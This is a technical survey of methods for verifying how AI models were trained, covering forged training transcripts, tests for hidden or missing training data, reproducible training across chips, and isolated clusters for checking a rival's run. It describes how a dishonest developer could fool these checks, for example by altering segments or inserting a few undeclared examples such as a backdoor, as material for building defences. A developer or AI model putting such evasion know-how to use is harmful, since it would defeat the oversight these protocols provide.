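Fang and colleagues attribute the failure of their searches for a genuine path partly to the forger's ignorance of details such as the true starting weights and the order of the data. A state knows both for its own model, and could submit its real transcript with only a few segments changed. Nearly every random check would then fall on genuine training. Both sides would have negotiated the interval, the tolerance and the number of checks, so only the random choice of segments to check could stay secret.

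Deposits are unlikely to deter such a prover. In the settings Su and colleagues recommend, the verifiers repeat 5% of the segments, so they have a 5% chance of finding a single altered one. With the paper's allowance for false alarms, the deposit would have to be about 21 times the value of a successful deception. A state that valued a hidden capability at $1 billion would have to deposit about $21 billion.

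Even with more computing power, a state that wanted to conceal data that shaped the model throughout training would have to falsify the path for most of the run. In the published tests, combining short intervals, relative tolerances and random checks would have exposed the forgeries that invented whole paths. A small change to a few segments is a more realistic danger. Su and colleagues' attack needs only about one extra gradient computation for each step it alters.

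The verifier can also make forgery harder by controlling when the prover commits to its records. Zhang's and Fang's groups both forged transcripts by working backwards from a finished model. Fang and colleagues recommend that the prover commit to all its data in advance and time-stamp the transcript. A verifier dealing with a state could also demand the hash of each checkpoint during the run, before the state knows what the final model will be. To forge a transcript backwards, the state would then have to complete the real run in secret first, on chips the verifier had not accounted for.

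If a forgery did pass, it would most undermine claims about training data. Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two non-overlapping halves, trained a model on one half and forged a passing transcript from the other. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that the same model would then appear both to have been trained on certain examples and not to have been trained on them.

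## Proving which data were used when the developer may be lying

Proof-of-learning was designed to show that somebody had done the work of training a model. A protocol can show this and still leave the verifier unsure which data were used. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes this harder problem. A developer who wants to hide a dataset has the true training transcript and may be willing to do extra computation, so forging a transcript has to take more computation than the developer could carry out, not just more than training requires.

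### Defining an honest record

Shavit calls a solution a proof-of-training-transcript. In his notation a transcript is T = {M, D, W}. D is the ordered batches of data, W is the checkpoints, and M is everything else someone would need to repeat the run, such as the settings, the random seed and the loss function. A protocol consists of rules for how the prover trains and reports, and a procedure V by which the verifier accepts or rejects the transcript. It should satisfy these requirements:

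- V accepts a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- V takes at most J units of computing time.
- No forging method that takes less than F units of time can produce a false transcript that V accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂.

A transcript counts as false only if it differs substantially from the real one, meaning that either the forger has inserted or deleted at least δ₃ data points or the settings are at least a distance δ₄ from the true ones. The verifier wants J to be small and F to be enormous. Shavit does not say how large δ₂ should be. With δ₂ = 0.01, a protocol would count as hard to forge under this definition even if 98% of forgeries passed.

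Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, narrowed the problem to verifying the training data, which they called proof-of-training-data. An honest prover trains on a dataset D\* with settings M\*, and obtains final weights W\* and a witness J\*, which in practice is the series of checkpoints. The verifier must accept this record with probability at least 1 − δ₁. If a dishonest prover claims that a dataset D ≠ D\* produced W\*, the verifier must reject with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever settings and witness the prover offers and whatever feasible computation it has done. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below ½.

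A protocol that met this definition would also serve as proof-of-learning, because the size of the dataset shows how much computation the training took. But it would not confirm the settings, including the loss function, so a developer could still lie about the objective.

Choi and colleagues split the task into two conditions. Uniqueness means that the prover cannot find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same final weights. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced. Without further rules, uniqueness fails because a prover could submit a consistent transcript claiming that its run started at the final weights, W\*, and took no steps.

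No known protocol provably meets the full definition, for the same reason that nobody can prove that proof-of-learning is secure. In the conference version, published later that year, Choi and colleagues therefore replace the two conditions with a list of attacks that a protocol should defeat.

### A seed made from the data

Zhang's group had forged transcripts by altering batches of data until they produced the updates the forger wanted. To do that, a forger has to know the weights at which the training program will use each batch. Choi and colleagues take this knowledge away by calculating the random seed from the dataset itself:

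s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are all the pieces of data, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The prover chooses the number r so that it can run the same data with several seeds. One public random generator turns s into the starting weights, and another turns s into the order of the data. The verifier repeats both calculations using only the hashes of the data.

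Changing a single character anywhere in the dataset changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the data. A forger who alters a batch therefore also changes the weights the model will have when it trains on that batch, so the alteration no longer has its intended effect. The prover can't compute the seed until the dataset is complete, so a run that follows the resulting order is evidence that the dataset existed before training began. The verifier can also check that the starting weights are exactly those the seed gives, instead of relying on a statistical test that Choi and colleagues consider loose enough to exploit.

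A forger might still try many random seeds, hoping that a run on innocent data ends at the real model's weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for most networks. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so rearranging them along with their connections gives a network that behaves identically but has its weights in different places. Even a layer of 10 neurons has about 3.6 million arrangements. All arrangements of the starting weights are equally likely, and rearranging the starting weights rearranges the final weights in the same way. If the arrangements lie far apart, a random start therefore has almost no chance of leading to one particular set of final weights. The argument fails for linear models, in which training leads to nearly the same weights from any start.

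Developers do not always have all their data when training begins. Choi and colleagues therefore let the prover compute a new seed for each new batch of data it receives, as long as each batch is large enough that the prover can't search for a convenient order.

The seed ties the order to the *declared* data, but it does not show that the training program read them. A developer that planned its lie before training could compute the seed from a clean dataset and train on different data. The verifier needs evidence from the checkpoints to catch this.

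### The memorisation test

A model usually has a slightly lower loss on passages it has just trained on than on similar passages that were not in its training data. Choi and colleagues measure this for a passage *d* at a checkpoint W:

M(*d*, W) = average loss on held-out passages at W − loss on *d* at W

The held-out passages are the last ones in the order that the seed fixes, and the prover leaves them out of training. The verifier then looks at how much M changed over the segment that ends at checkpoint Wᵢ:

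Δ(*d*, *i*) = M(*d*, Wᵢ) − M(*d*, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the average loss on held-out passages falls from 3.30 to 3.25 during a segment, while the loss on one declared passage falls from 3.28 to 3.05. M for that passage rises from 0.02 to 0.20, so Δ is 0.18. If the program had never used the passage, Δ would probably be close to zero.

Values of Δ for used and unused passages overlap, so one passage proves little and the verifier takes a sample. To test the order of the data, the verifier finds the median Δ over passages from the whole run and counts how many passages from the declared segment are above it. If the declared order were false, each passage would be equally likely to fall above or below the median, and a count of 65 or more out of 100 would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

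The same measurements give a bound on how much declared data the prover secretly left out. The verifier finds the value of Δ below which, say, 10% of the held-out passages fall. Passages that the prover declared but never used should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below that value. If κ is the share of the segment that the prover left out, these passages alone put κ × 10% of the declared segment in the low range. Whatever share the verifier observes there must be at least this large, so

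κ ≤ (share of declared passages in the low range) / (share of held-out passages in the low range)

If 1% of the declared passages are in the low range, the prover left out at most 1% / 10% = 10% of them.

This is only an upper bound. An honest prover might well have 1% of its passages in the low range by chance, which would give a bound of 10% even though nothing was missing. If the same prover left out half the segment, the verifier would expect to find 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5% in that range, which gives a bound of 55%. Choi and colleagues treat a high bound as a reason to re-run the segment, not as proof of cheating. The calculation also assumes that the missing passages are typical. If a prover left out only near-copies of passages it did use, the bound might be too low.

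### What the experiments caught

Choi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights. Pythia's makers published many checkpoints of each model and the exact order of the training data.

For the honest GPT-2 record, average memorisation of each segment was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it and then faded. Comparing the checkpoints with a false data order did not show this pattern. In the smallest Pythia model, the effect had nearly disappeared by the end of training, when the learning rate was low, but it was still clear in the one-billion-weight model. That is encouraging for larger models, although frontier models have far more than one billion weights.

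They then simulated dishonest provers.

One transcript joined two GPT-2 runs, switching from the first to the second after the ninth checkpoint. A prover could use this to hide whatever the second run had trained on before that point. The weights jumped at the switch, as in Jia and colleagues' spliced transcripts. The memorisation test also showed signs of the switch, because the later checkpoints had no trace of the segments before it, whereas an honest run would still have shown a fading trace.

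**Invented checkpoints.** To avoid a visible jump between two checkpoints, a forger can fill the gap with weighted averages of them. Choi and colleagues chose the averages carefully enough to make the loss on held-out data look normal, but the invented checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data segments that had supposedly produced them. A 1% sample of the data was enough to detect this.

**Missing data.** The researchers left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. With a 1% sample, the bound consistently distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training. It also worked on the two larger Pythia models, but was too loose to be much use on the 70-million-parameter one.

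**Extra data.** The researchers added undeclared data to one segment, either 50% more web text or 5% computer code. The memorisation test didn't detect it, because the verifier can't measure the loss on passages it doesn't have. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it with only the declared data gave a different result. A prover could suppress the unusual movement by leaving out some declared data to make room for the secret data, but then the bound on missing data should rise.

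The extra-data result matters most for a rival state. The memorisation test gives good evidence that the developer used most of the declared data, but almost no evidence that it used no other data. Checking a claim that some kind of data was excluded still depends on re-running segments of the training run. Checking random segments would probably reveal data added throughout the run, but Choi and colleagues concede that their defences would miss a modest amount added to a few segments.

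The low-compute tests let the verifier check every segment instead of a few. For each segment, it computes four sets of losses, each on a sample 1% of the segment's size: declared passages at the checkpoint before, declared passages at the checkpoint after, held-out passages, and passages from the rest of the run. Computing a loss takes about a third of the compute needed to train on the same passage, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the original training compute. This excludes re-running the suspicious segments and a few random ones.

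For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 1.3% of the compute would occupy 1,000 chips for about 39 days at a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each. A smaller sample might be enough, since the effect was visible with 0.1% of the data in the larger Pythia models.

Another advantage for the verifier, according to Shavit, is that it can keep some tests secret, because the prover has to commit to its transcript before it knows how the verifier will test it. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly does not reveal all its ways of detecting nuclear activity. The verifier could also check old transcripts with tests that nobody had thought of when the prover wrote them. But a state is unlikely to let a rival run undisclosed programs on its model weights, and would probably want to agree on the tests first.

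### Whether another dataset could explain the same model

Researchers have separately studied whether claims about training data can be proved at all. This work began with machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model, for example after a person asks a company to delete their records. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a company could fake unlearning without changing the model. The company keeps the real checkpoints and rewrites only the list of data. It replaces every batch that contained the unwanted example with another batch, trying many and choosing the one whose gradient is closest to the original. If all the differences are small enough to pass as hardware noise, the same checkpoints fit both the real list and the false one. Thudi and colleagues call such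 datasets forgeable. They conclude that nobody can prove from a training path alone that certain data were absent, and that an auditor has to examine the process itself.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, applied the idea to people who claim that a model used their data. They built false logs in which a given picture was not used, and succeeded for at least 98.8% of the pictures in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. They failed for outliers, which are examples unlike the rest of the data. This helps a verifier, because the data a state most wants to hide may well be outliers. Papers on engineering viruses have few close substitutes in ordinary web text, though a developer that also trained on a lot of legitimate biology would have closer ones.

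These results depend on how large a difference the verifier tolerates. Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, allow none. They give conditions under which no other set of data could have produced exactly the same update, and a program can check these conditions quickly on a real checkpoint. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. The earlier methods allowed small errors, but Baluta and colleagues found that such errors grow during training into an observable difference between the final models.

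A verifier that repeats a training step can require an exact match only if it uses the same kind of chips, software and seeds as the prover. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues therefore asked whether existing forgeries could pass as ordinary hardware noise. They trained four small models, with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, and measured how much the results differed when a step was repeated honestly. They then forged batches with the published methods and measured the resulting errors.

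When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, its error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in the two more precise number formats tested. In bfloat16, a less precise format widely used for large models, it was still about 100 times the largest honest error. Thudi and colleagues had proved that a forger can get its error below any fixed level above zero if the batches are large enough, but with batches of realistic size, the published methods produced errors far larger than honest ones.

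The forger came closer to succeeding when replacing a single example in a batch of 100. In bfloat16, the forger's error was between one and ten times the honest error. It was smallest for examples on which the model already had a low loss, because these have small gradients and hardly affect the update. Examples that strongly changed the weights were much harder to replace. A forger must also replace an example at every step that used it, and the error varied a lot during training.

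Suliman and colleagues also looked for perfect forgeries. For simple networks, finding one means solving a set of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Nearly all of them are useless, because a pixel must be a whole number from 0 to 255 and a label must name a real class. They conjecture that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use.

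Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, consider all the data points whose gradient lies within a distance ε of the original's. They prove that under mild assumptions the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as ε^((*d* − *r*)/2), where *d* is how many numbers describe a data point and *r* is, roughly, how many directions of change in the data leave the gradient unaffected. If *d* − *r* is 100 and ε is 0.01, the factor is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a random data point would practically never work as a forgery. Dixit and colleagues infer that forgers must use highly unusual data, which statistical tests could detect.

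A forger may easily find a suitable substitute for a training example even if very few would work, because it searches for one instead of drawing at random. The suitable examples also include close copies of the original, which look ordinary. *zkUnlearner* (2025) reports this weakness in its own scheme. Publicly verifiable random sampling makes it very unlikely that a forger can assemble the batches it wants, but it cannot prevent the forger from replacing one example with another that has nearly the same gradient. The scheme therefore compares examples and flags any whose effects are suspiciously similar.

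Choi and colleagues' seed blocks the original form of this attack even when the verifier must allow for noise. A substitute dataset has a different hash, which requires a different data order and different starting weights, so the real checkpoints don't fit it. Rewriting a whole dataset after training therefore looks infeasible if the protocol uses such a seed and a tight tolerance. A developer who prepared a few close substitutes before training would have a better chance. The remaining defence is to reproduce the developer's training steps exactly, which is one reason to develop methods like the one in Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

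### A few passages among millions

Choi and colleagues define a false dataset as any dataset that differs from the real one, but admit that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a difference of only a few data points. In their GPT-2 run, for example, if the prover left out one declared passage, a 1% sample would include that passage only one time in a hundred, and even then its single value of Δ might look normal. If the prover added a passage, re-running the right segment would take nearly 6% of the training compute, and the effect of one passage could be too small to distinguish from the noise of 1,000 steps.

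An error of a thousand passages matters little if the developer claims only that a model trained on nine billion tokens of mostly web text. The same error could make it false to claim that no document on a certain subject was used, or that nobody planted a backdoor, since a few examples may be enough to plant one. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. They also list ways to hide a change without falsifying the data, such as editing the weights slightly or temporarily using a lower learning rate than the transcript reports.

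Shavit's definition is more realistic here because it lets the parties choose how many changed data points count as a violation. Rival states would have to negotiate that number.

### Data that do not exist before training

The seed requires a finished dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its attempts during the run, and they depend on its weights at that point. The developer therefore can't hash them in advance. In 2023, Shavit and, separately, Choi and colleagues noted that their commitments did not extend to this kind of training, and left the problem open.

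Before reinforcement learning starts, a prover could commit to the starting weights, the list of tasks, the program that computes the reward and the random seeds. It could then commit to each round of attempts before making the update that uses them, much as Choi and colleagues' prover computes a new seed for each new batch of data. These commitments would stop the prover from rewriting the record after seeing the final model.

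But a hash of the attempts does not show that the model produced them. The developer could write some itself, or select them to teach a behaviour that the declared tasks and rewards would not have taught. To check, the verifier would have to regenerate a sample of attempts from the logged checkpoint and seed, score them, and repeat the update. Hardware noise is a bigger problem here than in pre-training, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token, and every later token in that attempt may then differ too. If the reward came from human raters, or the attempts involved a live website, the verifier could not repeat that part and would need other evidence of what happened.

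## Making a training run repeatable on different chips

A verifier needs a tolerance only because two computers can run the same training step and get slightly different weights. If the weights always matched to the last bit, the verifier could require an exact match, and a prover could no longer pass off a false update as noise.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. FP16, for example, uses 16 bits per number. Its largest value is 65,504, and near that value it can represent only every 32nd whole number. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add three FP16 numbers, *a* = 65,504, *b* = −65,504 and *c* = 1, in two different orders:

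- (*a* + *b*) + *c* = 0 + 1 = 1
- *a* + (*b* + *c*) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, *b* + *c* should be −65,503, but FP16 cannot represent that number and rounds it to −65,504, so the 1 is lost before the large numbers cancel.

Differences in training are usually much smaller, but one matrix multiplication can add thousands of products for each number it returns, and the errors build up over the run. Several things affect the order of these additions. A chip divides a long sum among its processing units, and different chips have different numbers of units. The software chooses among several kernels (small programs for the same operation), sometimes by timing them and keeping the fastest. In some kernels, each unit adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so even the same chip can give two different answers. When a run uses many chips, a communication library chooses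 the order in which to combine their partial sums based on the message size, the number of chips and the network layout.

A fixed order makes a run repeatable on one kind of chip. But Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CertiSum* that different manufacturers' chips also round intermediate results differently, so a fixed order alone doesn't make a run repeatable across them.

### What an exact match would change

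The forgeries by Fang and colleagues that took the least computation, and the tampering by Su and colleagues, both relied on the test's tolerance for small mismatches. An exact test fails a segment if even one bit of the weights is wrong. It also lets the verifier compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints, although the prover must still keep enough checkpoints to restart from. It cannot detect cheating in segments that the verifier never repeats.

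A state checking a rival's training run may not be able to reproduce it exactly by using the same hardware. The rival may have trained on domestic chips that the checking state cannot buy, or would not trust for the check. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get the same result on different hardware.

### Recording how the prover rounded

In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the prover and verifier both compute in FP64, a 64-bit format, and round each layer's output to FP32, a 32-bit format. Differences between chips first appear in the last digits, which the rounding removes. This works unless a value falls almost halfway between two FP32 numbers. For example, if both sides rounded to whole numbers, 2.5001 on the prover's chip would become 3, while 2.4999 on the verifier's would become 2, and the two runs would diverge.

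The prover therefore logs whether it rounded such values up or down, and the verifier copies the decision. For values already close to a permitted number, the prover marks the entry to be ignored, and the verifier rounds normally. If the prover's chip gave 3.0001 and the verifier's gave 2.9999, both would round to 3 on their own, but a verifier who copied the prover's "down" would get 2.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from a random start and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 (117 million weights), using Nvidia A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti chips. The final weights were identical in every pairing of prover and verifier, but rounding without the log failed to make them match. The prover's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as one without rounding or logging, and the verifier's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

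After compression, the log took up 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. The ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, so its log comes to roughly 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights fill less than 100 MB. Nearly all of the log is unneeded, because the verifier had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. But nobody can yet predict which values will need correcting.

A dishonest prover could also falsify the log. If *n* values lie near a halfway point, it can choose whichever it prefers of 2ⁿ slightly different models. All of them come from the declared data and settings, as long as the verifier follows the log only where its own value is also near halfway. The differences are small. Changing the chip moved the final weights by a distance of about 1, compared with 133 for changing the order of the data. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a prover could not plant a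 backdoor of its choice this way, but they leave open what it could achieve. Su and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, though their attacker had far more freedom at each step.

 

Srivastava and colleagues leave training across many chips to future work, and they acknowledge that the method's higher-precision arithmetic is slower. Frontier developers have been moving to lower-precision formats, with 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number, because these save time and memory.

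### Imitating the prover's chip

With Hawkeye, the prover trains as usual and only has to disclose which chip it used. The verifier imitates that chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Nvidia chips do most of their training arithmetic in Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers, and Nvidia does not fully document how these add and round. Badash and colleagues worked out these rules by feeding the cores carefully chosen numbers. For instance, to find how many digits a Tensor Core keeps, they had it add 1, −1 and a tiny third number, and shrank the third until it vanished from the result.

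For FP16, they found that Nvidia's Ampere chips add the first eight products to the running total and then the next eight, keeping 24 significant bits. The newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep 25. Both cut off extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value. The resulting simulators cover Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips and the formats FP16, BF16 and FP8. In tests on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 blocks, every simulated result matched the chip's bit for bit.

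One of their examples remains unexplained. They report a short sum that comes to 0 on an L40S (Ada Lovelace) and 0.0020 on an A100 (Ampere), yet they found that the two generations add in the same way. Something outside the Tensor Cores, such as how the software arranged the sum, may explain the difference.

Imitation is slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, over 100,000 times as long as on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Repeating one step of a 100,000-step, 10²⁵ FLOP run on the M4 Pro would take about a thousand years. Badash and colleagues argue that an auditor can tolerate the slowness because it needs to reproduce a computation only once, and they expect a GPU version to be faster. For now, the method suits a dispute that the parties have already narrowed to a single multiplication, as in the scheme of Arun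 and colleagues.

It also covers only matrix multiplication. Badash and colleagues have not yet built their simulators into a complete model, and they leave attention (the operation that relates each token to others in the text), convolutions, distributed training and other manufacturers' chips to later work.

### The price of deterministic training

A prover can instead choose kernels that always add numbers in the same order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) measures the overhead of doing this for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

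| Length of training passages | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 532 ms | 540 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999 ms | 1,038 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,130 ms | 1,222 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the added time comes from computing gradients for attention, where processing units must wait their turn to add to a shared total. This step alone ran 23% to 82% slower, and the slowdown was greater for longer passages. Better scheduling can make the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast, according to *DASH* (2026).

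In these tests, each chip processed its own share of the data. Large runs often also use tensor parallelism, which splits the matrix multiplications within a layer across several chips, so the chips must add up their partial results at every layer. For messages above 128 MB, the fast way to add them inside one machine was not deterministic, and the deterministic alternatives reduced communication bandwidth by 64% or 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate in one passage that the better alternative could make each step take 6% to 10% longer, and in another that the effect is probably small because chips can compute while they communicate. They have not measured the slowdown in a full training run. They propose a custom kernel that always adds the eight chips' results in the same order, but have not yet shown that it works.

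Their figures are therefore weak evidence of the overhead for a frontier model trained on thousands of chips. Their methods also make training repeatable only on the same kind of chip.

Rhyner and colleagues go further and avoid rounding during the additions. If the running total in the three-number example had room for −65,503, both orders would give 1. Their system, CertiSum, works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format whose products have so few digits that an ordinary 32-bit total can usually hold their sum exactly. In their training data, this was true of 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs, whatever the order of addition. CertiSum checks for exactness with little computation and recomputes the outputs it cannot certify. It sends attention and most of the weight-gradient calculations straight to slower, exact kernels.

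In a 200-step test of CertiSum, an 8-billion-weight model trained identically on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200. On the AMD chips, the result also stayed the same when the researchers changed how they divided the work. CertiSum increased the time per step by 12% to 61% with larger inputs and by up to 77% with smaller ones. An earlier system for replaying training on different hardware took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. CertiSum is the most promising result so far for rivals with different chips, but 200 steps is a very short run, and the prover has to train in this one format with this software.

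### Keeping the whole system repeatable

A deterministic kernel won't make a training run repeatable unless the compiler, the math and communication libraries, every custom kernel and the pipeline that shuffles and delivers the data also behave identically. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily results can stop matching. An autotuner may try hundreds of versions of a kernel with no information about which ones give identical results. A driver update can change a program's arithmetic even if the program itself is unchanged. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, limits its guarantee of determinism to one release on one platform.

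Critics can fairly object that developers would have to freeze their software or retest it after every update. This would burden honest developers too, and they might move work to unmonitored chips.

Developers have their own reasons to make training runs repeatable. Repeatable runs make bugs easier to find, and reinforcement learning can go wrong when the software that generates the model's attempts and the software that trains on them calculate different probabilities. According to *DASH*, deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry. Yang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V4, whose developers made their training system deterministic from end to end. They replaced Nvidia's closed matrix library, cuBLAS, with their own library, which they reported matched or beat a standard fast method in most major scenarios.

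Closed libraries have also become less of an obstacle. Yang and colleagues reverse-engineered cuBLAS's matrix arithmetic and matched its results bit for bit on H100, GB200 and GB300 chips, apart from a bug they found in the library. They also built a checker that can establish that two compiled kernels give identical results, so an autotuner can search for faster kernels without changing the arithmetic.

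The software can also change over time. To repeat a segment, the verifier needs the software versions that the prover used for it, so the prover could log each update in the transcript. Both sides would then have to keep the old software and suitable chips for as long as they wanted to be able to check the run. DeepSeek's example shows that a large developer can make its own system deterministic, but an outside verifier would still have to rebuild that system from the record.

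Reinforcement learning also needs repeatable text generation. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the output varies mainly because the software processes a prompt in batches of different sizes, which changes the order in which numbers are added. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the overhead of kernels that avoid this to about 34% and helped extend the approach to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that gives identical results on Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper chips, but only for a model's linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights. A verifier could therefore regenerate a model's attempts on suitable hardware.

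### When a chip makes a mistake

Chips occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. If that run had 100,000 steps and every error changed the weights, between one step in 1,000 and one in 100 would be impossible to reproduce. A verifier who repeated 300 random single steps of an honest run would then have a 26% to 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch.

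Repeating the failed check would not help, because the mistake is in the prover's original run. A cheating prover could also blame a deliberate change on a faulty chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest looking for statistical differences between random faults and tampering, but nobody has developed a reliable test. Until someone does, rival states that demanded exact matches would have to agree in advance on how many unexplained failures to allow and how to investigate them.

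## Checking a transcript without revealing it

Whoever checks a transcript sees material that a rival would want to steal. Even re-running one segment requires two full checkpoints, and a checkpoint from late in the run may be nearly as good as the finished model. The two sides could re-run segments in a sealed facility that releases only a verdict. Alternatively, the prover could keep everything on its own machines and give the verifier a cryptographic proof that the check succeeded. In both methods, the prover first commits to the transcript.

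### Committing to a large file

One hash of the whole transcript would fix its content. But to show that a particular batch belonged to it, the prover would have to hand over the entire transcript so that the verifier could recompute the hash. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the training data consist of four batches, d₁ to d₄. The prover hashes each batch, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root R, is left:

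h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∘ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∘ h₄)

R = H(h₁₂ ∘ h₃₄)

The prover publishes only R. If the verifier later asks for the third batch, the prover supplies d₃ with h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes d₃, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the outcome with R. A substituted batch would give a different root. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to what the prover must supply, so a dataset with a billion batches needs 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

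A hash hides a batch only if nobody can guess the batch's contents. A rival who suspected that d₄ was a particular public document could hash that document and compare the result with h₄. The prover can prevent this by adding a long secret random string to each batch before hashing it. A commitment also does not prove that the transcript is true, since a prover can commit to a forged one.

### A facility that both sides accept

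In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, an isolated set of computers that both sides accept. It has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, and it needs only enough computing power to repeat short segments. The procedure is as follows:

1. The prover keeps a transcript of the run and sends the verifier hashes of its contents.
2. The verifier chooses which segments to re-run and which data to examine. If it wants the segments with the largest updates, the prover must also report how far the weights moved between checkpoints.
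3. The verifier gives the cluster the hashes of the chosen items, and the prover gives it the items themselves. The cluster hashes the items to confirm that they match.
4. The cluster repeats the chosen segments and compares the results with the logged checkpoints.
5. It outputs "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.
6. If the transcript passes, the cluster can run further programs to check the agreed rules, for example by testing the final model on a benchmark or examining a sample of the data.

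A one-word verdict reveals very little. The weights of a model with 405 billion weights take up about 6.5 trillion bits, so copying them through one yes-or-no answer per second would take about 200,000 years. Small secrets are less safe, because a single answer could reveal whether the data included a particular document. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions and limit their number.

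The verifier has to trust that the cluster computes correctly, and the prover has to trust that it leaks nothing. Shavit suggests that a third party could run the cluster, or that the two sides could oversee it together. He also suggests building one cluster for each type of training chip, but expects that keeping them compatible with the provers' hardware could be difficult. Even under joint oversight, a state that suspected the chips' manufacturer of working with its rival would have reason to doubt both the cluster's verdict and its secrecy.

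### Doing without shared chips

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft written to invite criticism, recommends that researchers largely give up on building processors that two rival states can both trust. Its author cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only how impurities were distributed in the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to the draft they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

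The draft instead proposes putting at least three small, isolated clusters in the prover's data centre: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would use different hardware and software, so that a single flaw would be unlikely to affect them all. While the data centre is operating, network taps send hashes of its traffic to the verifier, and the prover keeps the plaintext. When the verifier challenges some of these hashes, the prover enters the matching plaintext, and an optical splitter copies it to every cluster. Each cluster checks the hashes, repeats the computation and produces a verdict, which leaves the facility only if all the clusters agree.

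The verifier's cluster now holds the prover's secrets, so the prover has to control what that cluster sends out. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of every outgoing message to compare with the output of its own cluster. The verifier's machine could still encode secrets in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses, so each message passes through a device belonging to the prover, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back and resets the timing. The verifier's machine gets a copy of the result, so it can detect any change the prover makes to the message.

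The fast chips needed to repeat a training step are also the hardest to secure, so the draft uses a small, simple computer to direct an ordinary AI chip that nobody needs to trust. The small computer sends the chip the inputs but not the result the prover claimed. A sabotaged chip can't copy a result it hasn't received, so it can pass the check only by doing the computation correctly.

In this design, each side relies on its own small computer. Both must also be able to inspect the shared optical parts, which is much easier than inspecting a processor. A basic splitter, for example, is two or more glass fibres fused together. The prover's cluster could block an unfavourable verdict by disagreeing with the others, but that would trigger an investigation. The verifier's cluster could leak information one bit at a time by disagreeing deliberately, so the two sides would need to agree on how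 many faults to tolerate.

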